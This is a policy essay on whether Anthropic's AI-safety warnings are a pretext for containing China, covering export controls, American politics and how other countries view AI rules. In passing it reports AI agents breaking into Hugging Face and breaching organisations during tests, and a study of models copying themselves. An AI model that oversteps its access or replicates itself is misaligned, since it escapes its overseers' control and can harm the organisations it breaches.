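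Liu Shaoshan directs research on embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines) at an institute in Shenzhen. He argued that the warnings raise Anthropic's status, because once people believe that a country's safety and even civilisation depend on AI, they see its developers as "strategic infrastructure" rather than normal businesses. Scholars of international relations call this kind of argument securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival to justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Liu's point applies whether or not the speaker is sincere, and it would apply equally to a Chinese developer that Beijing treated as a national asset.

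These three people were speaking for themselves, but a state newspaper chose whom to interview and what to print. Their views are evidence of the reasoning behind the containment charge, though poor evidence of how many Chinese scholars accept it.

### Testing the containment argument

The Chinese replies can be combined into an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The measures that Anthropic wants restrict China more than the United States.
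2. They preserve the American lead.
3. Anthropic sells its models in competition with open Chinese ones.
4. Therefore its concern for safety is a pretext.

China bears the burden of everything Anthropic requested in the January 2025 essay and in *2028*, and in practice it bears most of the burden of what the September essay proposed. Export controls were already in force when Amodei wrote, and Washington can tighten them without China's consent, whereas limits on the pace of American development still needed an agreement or a law. The controls are also severe. *2028* cites an analysis which found that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company, who described the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China as "huge, really huge".

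Pacing would have the opposite effect. A limit on progress at the frontier slows the companies that have reached it, most of which are American, and lets the others catch up. If the government enforced Amodei's whole plan, American developers might give up as much as Chinese ones. So whether the first premise is true depends on whether the domestic half of the plan takes effect. In November Amodei proposed federal legislation that included a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also backed three chip bills in Congress, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). If Congress passed the chip bills and ignored the speed limit, Chinese critics would have good reason to feel they were right.

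Anthropic says it wants to preserve the American lead, but it is less clear whether the controls have succeeded. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, the United States has about 16 times China's computing power, yet the best Chinese models perform about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. It attributes part of the Chinese models' performance to their developers' use of American chips.

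An American lead also differs from a lead for Anthropic. Export controls protect OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic, so they give it no advantage over its closest competitors. Refusing customers with Chinese owners costs Anthropic sales that a less strict competitor could take. A company interested only in its own market share would find these policies less attractive than the containment argument suggests, although it would still gain from the absence of cheap Chinese alternatives.

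Those Chinese alternatives often cost a fraction of what American models do, and NDTV reports that they threaten to take market share from Anthropic and OpenAI. Most leading Chinese developers let anyone download their best models and build on them for free. This has made the models popular but not very profitable, and China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The bigger threat to Anthropic is therefore customers refusing to pay high prices when a free model is nearly as good, rather than Chinese companies taking its revenue directly.

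Anthropic's own words in *2028* are the best evidence for Xiao's point. Anthropic hopes for a future in which Chinese AI companies "do not compete for global market share outside of a narrow group of autocracies". It also wants to promote American AI abroad to deny China's industry the "global footholds" it needs. This would greatly help Anthropic's sales, but the connection with safety is indirect, since a Kenyan hospital that chose a cheap Chinese model would not make it harder for an American developer to keep control of its own models.

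In September 2025 Amodei answered a similar suspicion about chips. Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that support for controls was not "some attempt to manipulate and order the chip market", since Anthropic applied the same policy "at every layer". He meant that the company also restricts access to its own models. This consistency does not rule out a commercial motive, because Anthropic benefits both when Chinese developers lack chips and when they cannot learn from Claude.

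All three premises are therefore largely true, with some doubt about the first. But the conclusion does not follow, because Anthropic would benefit from the measures just as much if its motives were mixed.

Some evidence counts against the view that American safety arguments are a pretext for containing China. People need a pretext when their audience would not accept the real reason, and wanting to stay ahead of China is acceptable in Washington. President Trump wants this too, though he denounced Amodei's essay. Amodei had also asked for chip controls on openly strategic grounds 20 months before he called for pacing. If he only wanted to contain China, he did not need to ask American developers to slow down as well, which angered the president whose support he needed.

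It is harder to judge whether Amodei would still want a slowdown if it meant America losing its lead. The Indian Express reports that he thinks a slowdown must not allow Beijing to overtake the United States and its allies. He might set that condition because he cares mainly about American power, or because he believes a Chinese lead would itself be a catastrophe. The condition gives Chinese readers a reason to doubt that safety is his first priority, but not to conclude that he doesn't care about it.

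The same argument would apply to Beijing if it asked Washington to lift its chip controls in the name of global cooperation on safety. Lifting them would require concessions mainly from the United States, reduce the American lead and help Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic. Anyone who thinks such facts make Amodei's concern a pretext would have to say the same about Beijing's. Anthropic's *2028* makes a similar accusation, suggesting that Chinese officials and state media call export controls futile because they are "likely angling to influence US policymakers". Chinese regulators have warned that AI may go beyond human control, so both sides could be sincerely concerned and still have an interest in how the other responds.

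### Whether a lead buys time for safety

The best defence of Anthropic's position is that the China measures make restraint at home possible. If American developers slowed down and close Chinese rivals did not, those rivals would soon be building the most dangerous systems. A long lead would let American developers pause to test a model and fix its faults without being overtaken. On this view, the chip controls and the call for pacing are parts of the same safety plan and do not contradict each other as Xiang claims they do.

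Some simple arithmetic shows how this would work. Let L be the present American lead, in months. Let D be the number of months by which American developers delay a dangerous capability for the sake of safety, and C the number of months by which export controls delay Chinese developers in reaching it. When the Americans reach that capability, their remaining lead will be

L + C − D

Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. If American developers had a lead of 6.5 months and delayed by 12, Chinese developers would reach those levels 5.5 months before them, unless the controls slowed the Chinese developers by at least that much. If the Americans waited two years, the controls would have to slow Chinese developers by at least 17.5 months. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which is just long enough to cover the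 extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety work.

This calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. But if Chinese developers rely on distillation as heavily as Anthropic claims, they would have less to copy when American models stopped improving, and would probably slow down too. America's existing lead would then allow a longer delay. Anthropic's claim about distillation supports its call for pacing but weakens its argument that America needs a much longer lead first. Mowshowitz, who agrees with Amodei on this point, summarises the November essay as saying that the United States already has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

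A lead also helps with safety only if the company that has it is willing to slow down. In Anthropic's preferred future for 2028, the American lead "is growing", which would not happen if developers were using it to slow down. The September essay is more convincing as a safety plan because it calls on them to do so. Even then, a lead over China would not reduce competition between American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic could be two years ahead of every Chinese developer and still rush out their models for fear of each other. The plan would therefore need agreement on limits within the United States, which the controls on China could not replace.

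American developers have not always been careful while ahead. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face when American models already led, and Anthropic's models breached three organisations during badly configured tests. The Global Times could reasonably ask why a longer American lead would be safer for everyone else. Anthropic can cite figures showing that Chinese developers' safeguards are worse on some measures, but American safeguards could still be inadequate.

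The editorial's claim that isolating China would raise the risk of losing control of AI has some merit, because developers who don't hear about each other's accidents are more likely to repeat them. But governments can share information about accidents without selling chips, so the claim is a better argument for safety talks than against export controls. It would be a stronger argument against the controls if they made Beijing unwilling to talk at all.

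### How much a lead is worth

Anthropic's case in *2028* also depends on the assumption that even a short lead in AI could be dangerous, because a new military capability would reach the field "in weeks, not years". The paper describes competition on four fronts: the intelligence of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad and each country's political resilience. Anthropic considers intelligence the most important.

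Historical research by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, casts doubt on this. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, published in 2024, two years before Anthropic's paper, he studied how earlier industrial revolutions changed the balance of economic power. Ding concludes that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through its whole economy than from inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding thinks this happened because America trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, who could put new machinery to use in one industry after another. In the late twentieth century Japan led in parts of the electronics industry but did not overtake the United States.

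If AI follows this pattern, a country's power will depend on how well its factories, hospitals and government offices learn to use AI, not on whether its best model is six months ahead. That learning could take decades. Ding has also argued, in a 2023 article on what he calls China's "diffusion deficit", that observers overrate China because they measure its inventions and overlook its difficulty in spreading them. This conflicts with Anthropic's more pessimistic scenario, in which China gains an advantage by adopting slightly weaker models faster than the democracies do.

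Anthropic partly allows for Ding's argument, since it counts adoption as a front in the competition and concedes that intelligence alone is not enough. It can also reply that his cases concern economic growth, while some uses of AI need very little diffusion. If a Chinese developer had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, a small team in a Chinese intelligence agency could have used it to search for flaws in American infrastructure before AI had spread through the rest of the economy. The risk that AI systems will soon improve themselves also has no precedent in the history of electricity.

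Ding's research therefore challenges Anthropic's claims about economic and political leadership more than its fears about hacking. It is also awkward for both Anthropic and its Chinese critics. If short leads matter little for national power, America can slow down for safety without losing much strategic advantage, and the demand for a lead "as large as possible" is much less urgent. But if widespread use matters most, chip controls could harm China more than Amodei intended. Companies need chips to run models as well as to train them, as *2028* explains, so a shortage limits how many doctors and engineers can use AI. That is hard to reconcile with his assurance in January 2025 that he did not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

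### What cooperation means without chips

The calculation above treats C as the effect of export controls, but a voluntary Chinese delay would have the same effect. If both countries waited a year, the American lead would still be six and a half months afterward. An agreement could therefore replace stricter controls if each side could check what the other was doing.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American research organisation, asked why China would agree to cooperate. She told the Associated Press that each country wants to make sure the other cannot hold a technological chokepoint over it. If the United States wants cooperation on frontier safety while restricting access to computing power, she said, the obvious question for Beijing is "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

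Some forms of cooperation do not depend on chips. The two governments can warn each other about an AI system that is out of control, and their scientists can compare methods of testing. Each side benefits whether it is ahead or behind. In November, Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which he can support without changing his mind on export controls.

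An agreement to slow down is hard to combine with American restrictions on China's supply of computing power. China would have to promise not to catch up while the United States kept the restrictions and about 16 times as much computing power. Even a limit that applied equally to both countries would preserve the American lead, so a Chinese negotiator who fully accepted the danger of AI could still refuse. The negotiator would also wonder whether the United States would use the pause to make its models safer or to build more data centres.

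Anthropic has suggested two reasons why China might cooperate anyway. *2028* predicts that a commanding lead would give the United States "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. That would be cooperation under pressure, and including trade will strengthen the suspicion that the leverage is not only for safety. The June essay offers a reward instead. A country that met the coalition's standards could join and get access to its chips, but those standards include rejecting the use of AI for repression. China's government could therefore obtain the chips only by changing how it controls its citizens, even if Chinese developers built their models carefully.

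## How American politics reads calls for restraint and Chinese statements on safety

Chinese state newspapers read Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay on pacing as a plan to hold China back, while President Trump thought slowing AI down would help China. Two days after the essay appeared, he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and added that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). But China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering" that same day.

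### The argument that restraint helps China

The argument against restraint is that American rules would slow American developers while Chinese developers carried on, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than whatever danger the rules prevented. Vice President J. D. Vance made part of this case at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes his warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and his complaint that authoritarian governments had stolen AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance. Vance also advised officials to ask, whenever a big established company requested safety rules, whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. A critic can suspect safety rules of helping China and established companies at once, since the same law could protect Anthropic from American startups and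 help China catch up with both.

Trump's position changed less over the autumn than the headlines suggest. On 13 September, the day before he wrote of a conspiracy, he told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails" on AI but that "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger, according to KIOS's *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (2026). On 8 November he told CBS's *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America in "a deep second position" behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). He had said much the same in September, though the second remark may have been a gesture to the winners of the midterms five days earlier, in which his party lost the House and Senate. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) called that result "an extraordinary midterm repudiation".

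Trump also defines a guardrail narrowly. "You know what the guardrail is? The Department of Justice," he told Time magazine in late September, as reported in Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026). The threat of prosecution may deter a reckless company, but prosecutors normally act after someone has broken a law, whereas pacing is meant to prevent accidents. In the same interview, Trump said he had dined with Amodei and found Amodei's views only "a little bit different" from his own.

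The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) reported that Trump blamed a conspiracy "perpetuated by China", but the remarks it quotes from him do not go that far. He came closer to accusing China of organising the campaign for restraint in a phone call to Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, he said that people who criticise AI were "playing right into the hands" of its opponents, and that these "could also be China". He was describing the critics as useful to China, which they could be even if they were sincere.

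Trump also told CBS that China has no guardrails. His interviewer, Ross Douthat, objected that Beijing has the guardrails of a totalitarian state, as Lautier recounts in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. Douthat was right, since Chinese regulators already make developers test their models against a long list of risks. But most of those rules concern what a model may tell the public. They give little reason to think that Chinese developers would slow down if American ones did, and Trump's argument depends on the assumption that they would not.

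The strength of the argument about competition with China depends on the rule. California's SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish what they were already publishing, so it can hardly delay American progress by months, though a limit on the pace of AI research could. Politicians who make the same argument about China against both are treating a serious objection to limiting research as an objection to SB 53.

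Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law with a research affiliation at Yale, has written the fullest reply. He calls the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it rests on three assumptions: that a lead gained by deregulating will last, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that the extra speed makes a country safer. He disputes the first with figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. If leads vanish that quickly, he argues, it makes no sense to give up safeguards for them. A supporter of the race could use the same figures to argue that America can't risk even a short delay.

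Much of Abiri's evidence on the second assumption comes from environmental law, including a review that found environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. This evidence supports him against people who say that reporting duties will mean losing the race. It is less useful for judging a pause, because a limit on a factory's emissions still lets its engineers invent as fast as they can.

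The third assumption is where the disagreement really lies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set out three dangers of racing: a rival may overtake you, the race may start a war, and everyone may lose control of the AI. The claim that restraint helps China counts only the first. Leaving war aside, suppose that a year's delay raises the chance of a Chinese lead by p and lowers the chance of losing control of AI by q. If those outcomes would do harm H and K respectively, the delay is worthwhile when

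q × K > p × H

If a delay raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 20 percentage points (p) and lowers the chance of losing control of AI by 5 (q), both figures invented for illustration, it is worthwhile only if losing control would be more than four times as bad as a Chinese lead. Someone who expects human extinction from losing control and a bad century from a Chinese lead will readily accept the delay, while someone who thinks the danger is a hoax sets q at zero and sees no benefit in any delay. Trump's argument about China therefore depends on his dismissal of the danger, and a listener who takes the danger seriously can agree with everything he says about Beijing and still want to slow down.

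### Where the factions differ

*Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's allies in the technology industry see the warnings as "a cynical ploy by the field's dominant players". David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture a year earlier, wrote that Amodei and Sam Altman should "go ahead" and slow down if they found their unreleased models frightening. But he said they should "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic", because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge product-liability claims. House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed that the companies did not need Congress, and said that a moratorium would let China overtake America.

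Sacks's new charge, that the companies fear liability, differs from his old one, that they seek regulatory capture. A company can seek regulatory capture whether or not its product is dangerous, but it has much less reason to fear liability unless its product might hurt someone. If Sacks is right about the motive, the companies' warnings become more believable, because they expect to pay for the harm they are warning about.

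The argument that restraint helps China also seems to apply when companies choose it themselves. If OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily stopped for a year, Chinese developers would gain on them just as quickly as if Congress had ordered it. Perhaps Sacks and Johnson expect other American companies to keep going and preserve the national lead. That is a reasonable reply, but it also explains why neither company wants to stop alone. Or Sacks and Johnson may not believe the companies will stop, in which case "go ahead" is a fair test of the companies' sincerity, though a company that keeps going may only be afraid of its competitors.

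Republicans do not all share this view. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that some in Washington dismissed the warnings as a money grab. Five days earlier, Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) cited a report by the broadcaster MS NOW that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers took the risks seriously. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* reported that Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon told a conference "This is a hinge in history" and took a position close to that of the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders.

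| Politicians | What they proposed |
|---|---|
| President Trump | Prosecution of companies that "do bad things" |
| Speaker Johnson (Republican) | Restraint by the companies themselves, and a summit with their leaders |
| Senators Thune (Republican) and Klobuchar (Democrat) | A duty to test for catastrophic risks and report them |
| Senators Hawley (Republican) and Durbin (Democrat) | A law that classifies AI systems as products |
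| Senator Sanders (independent) and Representative Casar (Democrat) | A ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced development, and up to 20 years in prison for violators |

Many conservatives who want AI rules distrust the companies as much as Sacks does, but suspect them of wanting to escape regulation. When Trump prepared an order against state AI laws in late 2025, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that stripping states of this power was "a subsidy to Big Tech" (Duffy's *Trump says he'll sign executive order blocking state AI regulations* (2025)). The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 that July to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. Joel Thayer, who runs a technology policy group in Washington, complained that people now label any plan to override state laws "a gift to big tech" before they examine it (Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could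 Change the Politics of AI* (2026)). Supporters and opponents of AI rules can therefore each accuse the other side of serving corporate interests, and either can do so without reading the bill.

Democrats found the warnings more alarming but were divided, according to Basu, over whether to shut development down. Their proposals ranged from Sanders's ban to a select committee that could compel testimony. Basu describes them as "skeptical of the labs, spooked by their warnings", and polls found the same combination of distrust and belief in the wider public.

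The Defense Department suggested that the companies had another motive, ideology. After Amodei's essay, it posted a graphic promising "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good, and it has supplied much of the money and many of the people for research on AI risk. The slogan presents concern about AI as a foreign ideology, which casts suspicion even on safety advocates with no financial stake.

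The election weakened the president's influence over the issue but did not settle it. Evan Swarztrauber, a policy consultant, had predicted in October that a Democratic victory large enough to take the Senate could push Republicans towards tougher bills. In early December Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, was planning to reintroduce a bill on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers. He objected to a federal proposal to override state laws for three years because "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

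### The race as a commercial argument

People who want restraint in turn accuse companies of talking about beating China for profit. The most detailed account is Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, and two others.

Some of its examples concern money. It cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public funding to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch". Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. The Pentagon's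 AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and in the same period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won a deal worth $249 million. These sums show that the companies stood to gain, but not that their arguments about China won the contracts, since the Pentagon may have wanted their software anyway.

Other examples concern regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047, the California safety bill, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 comments on the government's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited competition with it as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and relax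 copyright restrictions on training data. More data centres would clearly matter in a race. The copyright request is more suspicious, because OpenAI would have wanted free training data even without Chinese competition.

The companies also disagree about how America can beat China, and each prefers the method that suits its business. Anthropic, whose models compete with Chinese ones, wants to keep chips from China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Self-interest seems to have had a good deal of influence on the remedy each company chose, though the companies may not have invented the threat itself out of self-interest.

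Transformer also has interests, which it discloses. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose founder now works at Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded research organisations that shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China. The article nevertheless criticises both that side and the deregulators for how they use the race, which a mouthpiece for its funder would be unlikely to do. The article is less independent of Ó hÉigeartaigh than it may look, and Abiri also cites him.

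Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it a "dangerous fiction" that the US and China are racing towards a decisive strategic advantage, meaning an AI so powerful that the first to build it could dominate the other for good. He thinks that believing in this race could start it. His claim is narrower than "there is no race", but some writers on the left drop the qualification. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* calls the China threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation" by executives and officials.

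That goes too far, for the same reason that Trump's question about bankrupt industries did. Who profits from pointing out how capable Chinese models are doesn't change how capable they are. 80,000 Hours estimated that the best of them were about half a year behind the American ones. China's State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Defence officials would have reason to pay attention even without any lobbying.

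China's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and is about spreading AI through industry. In the five-year plan published in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for AGI, and it has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power for one big project. According to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, the Communist Party asks "what can this technology do for my economic, political and social goals". Rendall and colleagues, who want America to put safety first, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

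China spends far less than America on frontier models, but it is also short of chips, so its lower spending could be due to American export controls as much as to modest ambitions. A Chinese developer could also build something dangerous without orders from Beijing. If DeepSeek caught up with Anthropic for purely commercial reasons during an American pause, America would still lose its lead. The evidence that China is not yet racing to superintelligence is therefore a strong argument against a crash programme to get there first, but only a weak one against worrying about how long a pause can safely last.

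### Whether Chinese safety statements are sincere

American politicians who distrust Amodei's motives tend to distrust Chinese motives more. In spring 2026 Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, said Sanders was walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign against data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

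A sceptic can explain Chinese talk of safety as a way to protect the regime, win friends abroad, or delay the Americans. The third explanation is the weakest. A country half a year behind would gain if the leading country stopped, so a government seeking delay should have welcomed Amodei's essay and quoted it widely, but Beijing attacked it. The essay's demand for chip controls may explain some of the hostility, but Chinese officials could have praised the slowdown and rejected the controls, much as Amodei praises the hotline with Beijing while keeping the controls.

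Regime security explains a lot more, including why "core socialist values" are at the top of the standards that the China Media Project examined. The Communist Party leadership's July 2024 call for a system to oversee AI *anquan* (safety or security) appeared in a passage on public security that also covered food, medicines and biological hazards, which suggests that the leaders had physical accidents in mind as well as dissent. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks, and in the same session he urged the country to become self-reliant in advanced chips. He was addressing the people who run China, so his remarks are less likely to have been a show for foreigners, although state media published them. They fit a government that wants AI to be both powerful and obedient, but they don't establish that he shares Amodei's fears.

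American advocates of cooperation often say that China's leaders treat AI as a tool for the economy and are not chasing superintelligence. They also say that those leaders take the danger of losing control seriously. Both claims can be true, since Chinese regulators have warned about loss of control in general terms, but there is some tension between them. A government that does not expect superintelligence soon has little reason to worry about losing control of it, so every document that shows China isn't racing is also weak evidence that its leaders are not very worried.

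The China AI Safety and Development Association is the best case for the diplomatic explanation. It launched around the Paris summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest traced its origins for the Carnegie Endowment in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). The association is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry, and its main work at the start was to represent China in discussions abroad. It had no power to stop a Chinese company from releasing a model. Its name also changes with the audience, with "development" coming before "safety" in the Chinese version.

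The body's origin suggests the opposite. According to the Carnegie account, the push for it came largely from well-connected experts who had spent years talking to foreign colleagues about the dangers of advanced AI. They included Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. The state then backed the plan. The experts may have been worried about AI while the officials who approved the plan wanted a say in international discussions, and those two motives together could have produced a body very much like this one.

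Scientists' research provides better evidence. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that it had given two AI models the necessary tools and told them to copy themselves. Meta's model succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and a model from Alibaba, a Chinese company, in 90 per cent. Copying files on request is far from escaping, so the result is less alarming than the team made it sound. But the study is quite good evidence of motive, because a propagandist is unlikely to have chosen a test in which the Chinese model looked more dangerous.

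The paper was one of many. Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, reported in its 2025 survey *State of AI Safety in China* that the monthly number of Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year. Concordia benefits professionally from the field's growth, and researchers everywhere write papers to get promoted. But anyone can download the papers and check whether they deal with deception and loss of control or with censorship. Together with the speeches that Chinese experts gave in Chinese to audiences at home, the papers make it hard to argue that all Chinese concern about AI safety is meant for foreign audiences.

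The critics of Sanders's panel called scientists "officials", and the line between the two is blurred in China. Yao and his colleagues depend on the state for their jobs and laboratories, and the deletion of Lao Dongyan's posts shows what they may not discuss. Their silence about the party's own uses of AI is therefore no evidence of what they think. Their technical warnings are better evidence, because nobody obliged them to take up the subject. Americans can mistake Beijing's position for the view of Chinese scientists, just as a Chinese newspaper would be wrong to take Trump's word "hoax" as the view of American computer scientists. One Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025 complained that the Trump administration's AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", had made life very difficult for people in China who argue for guardrails.

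## How other countries read safety arguments

Few governments outside the United States and China have a frontier developer to protect. Most people elsewhere will use AI built abroad, so their officials want to know who will get the technology and on what terms. These officials can believe a warning about AI and still distrust a remedy that richer countries designed.

### Kicking away the ladder

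The best-known statement of this distrust is the economist Ha-Joon Chang's book on trade, *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002). Chang argues that Britain and the United States grew rich behind tariffs and subsidies, then pressed poorer countries not to use them. Britain protected its manufacturers for over a century before it turned to free trade in the 1840s, and American tariffs on manufactured goods averaged 40 per cent or more for much of the nineteenth century.

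American AI developers built their leading models before any law required outside tests. If a treaty now required these tests of everyone, a new company in Lagos or Jakarta would have to pay for tests that OpenAI did not have to undergo at the same stage. *The AI Race* (2025), from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, adds that American and European rules are diverging and that this makes things harder for countries short of infrastructure and technical skill.

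But Chang's comparison fits limits on access better than rules about testing. Laws like California's and New York's would not cover a Kenyan startup that adapts somebody else's model, but a shortage of chips or being refused access to the best models would hold it back.

The comparison also assumes that poorer countries would be giving up something useful. Chang argues that tariffs helped young industries grow, whereas a country that skips safety tests may get its models sooner but exposes its own citizens to their faults. Economists also dispute Chang's history. Douglas Irwin objected that Chang studied only countries that had succeeded, and did not check whether others had protected their industries and stayed poor.

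Some developing countries are also writing their own AI laws. In *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, Chowdhury and Das (2026) name Bangladesh, Ghana, Rwanda and Indonesia, and worry that these countries lack the institutions to make the laws work.

AI could by itself close off a path to economic growth. Many developing countries hope to move from farming straight to selling digital services abroad, but AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* warns that advanced AI could do that work more cheaply. If so, slowing frontier AI development would give these countries more time to grow their economies.

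### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear powers, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate disarmament. India never joined. After India's 1998 tests, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". Rules that let today's leaders in AI keep powerful systems and deny them to others would invite the same complaint.

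*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to give an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. According to one, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Other works warn that a club of advanced countries controlling the supply of chips would divide countries into ranks, as critics say the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did. A proposal called "Chips for Peace" comes closest to copying the treaty's bargain. Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely and withhold chips from countries that stayed out.

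The nuclear comparison understates how much a country would lose if it were excluded from AI. A country can give up the bomb and still have electricity and modern hospitals, but AI has uses across the whole economy. Non-nuclear countries also benefited from the Non-Proliferation Treaty because their neighbours gave up the bomb too. The bomb's destructive power was clear after Hiroshima, but governments do not agree on the dangers of AI.

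In another respect the comparison overstates the power of the leading countries, because some AI models, unlike bombs, can be downloaded. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that ranked third on one index, behind two Claude models, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). A government without access to Claude can run Kimi K3 on its own servers, if it can get enough chips.

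### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first global AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, was mainly about safety. In a joint declaration, 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models. China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia all signed, so the warning did not come only from rich countries. The signatories also welcomed policies that would help developing countries build their own AI capacity.

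By the Paris summit of February 2025, access to AI had moved ahead of safety. The final statement's first priority was wider access to reduce digital divides, and its second listed safety alongside openness, ethics and trust. China and India signed, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain, which had organised the Bletchley summit, complained that the statement did too little about national security.

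India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and grouped the work under seven themes. One was "safe and trusted AI", and the others covered skills, social inclusion, science, efficiency, shared computing and data, and economic growth. The American delegation came to sell American technology. According to Arindrajit Basu's *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026), a White House adviser said the delegation wanted to "make sure the world uses the American AI stack", meaning everything from chips upwards.

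These texts show which priorities governments could agree on, and those depend a good deal on the host. They are not evidence that developing countries had stopped believing in the danger. Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* disputes the idea that safety delays adoption, and Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk* criticizes governments for cutting back their rules and describes the cutbacks as dangerous for democracy.

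Leaders who talk about access to AI have different complaints. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the UN General Assembly in September 2024 that AI was creating an oligopoly of knowledge, held by a few companies in even fewer countries. That is a reason to be wary of depending on foreign AI. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, told an African AI summit in Kigali in April 2025 that the continent must not fall behind again, which is a reason to adopt foreign AI quickly.

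### China's offer

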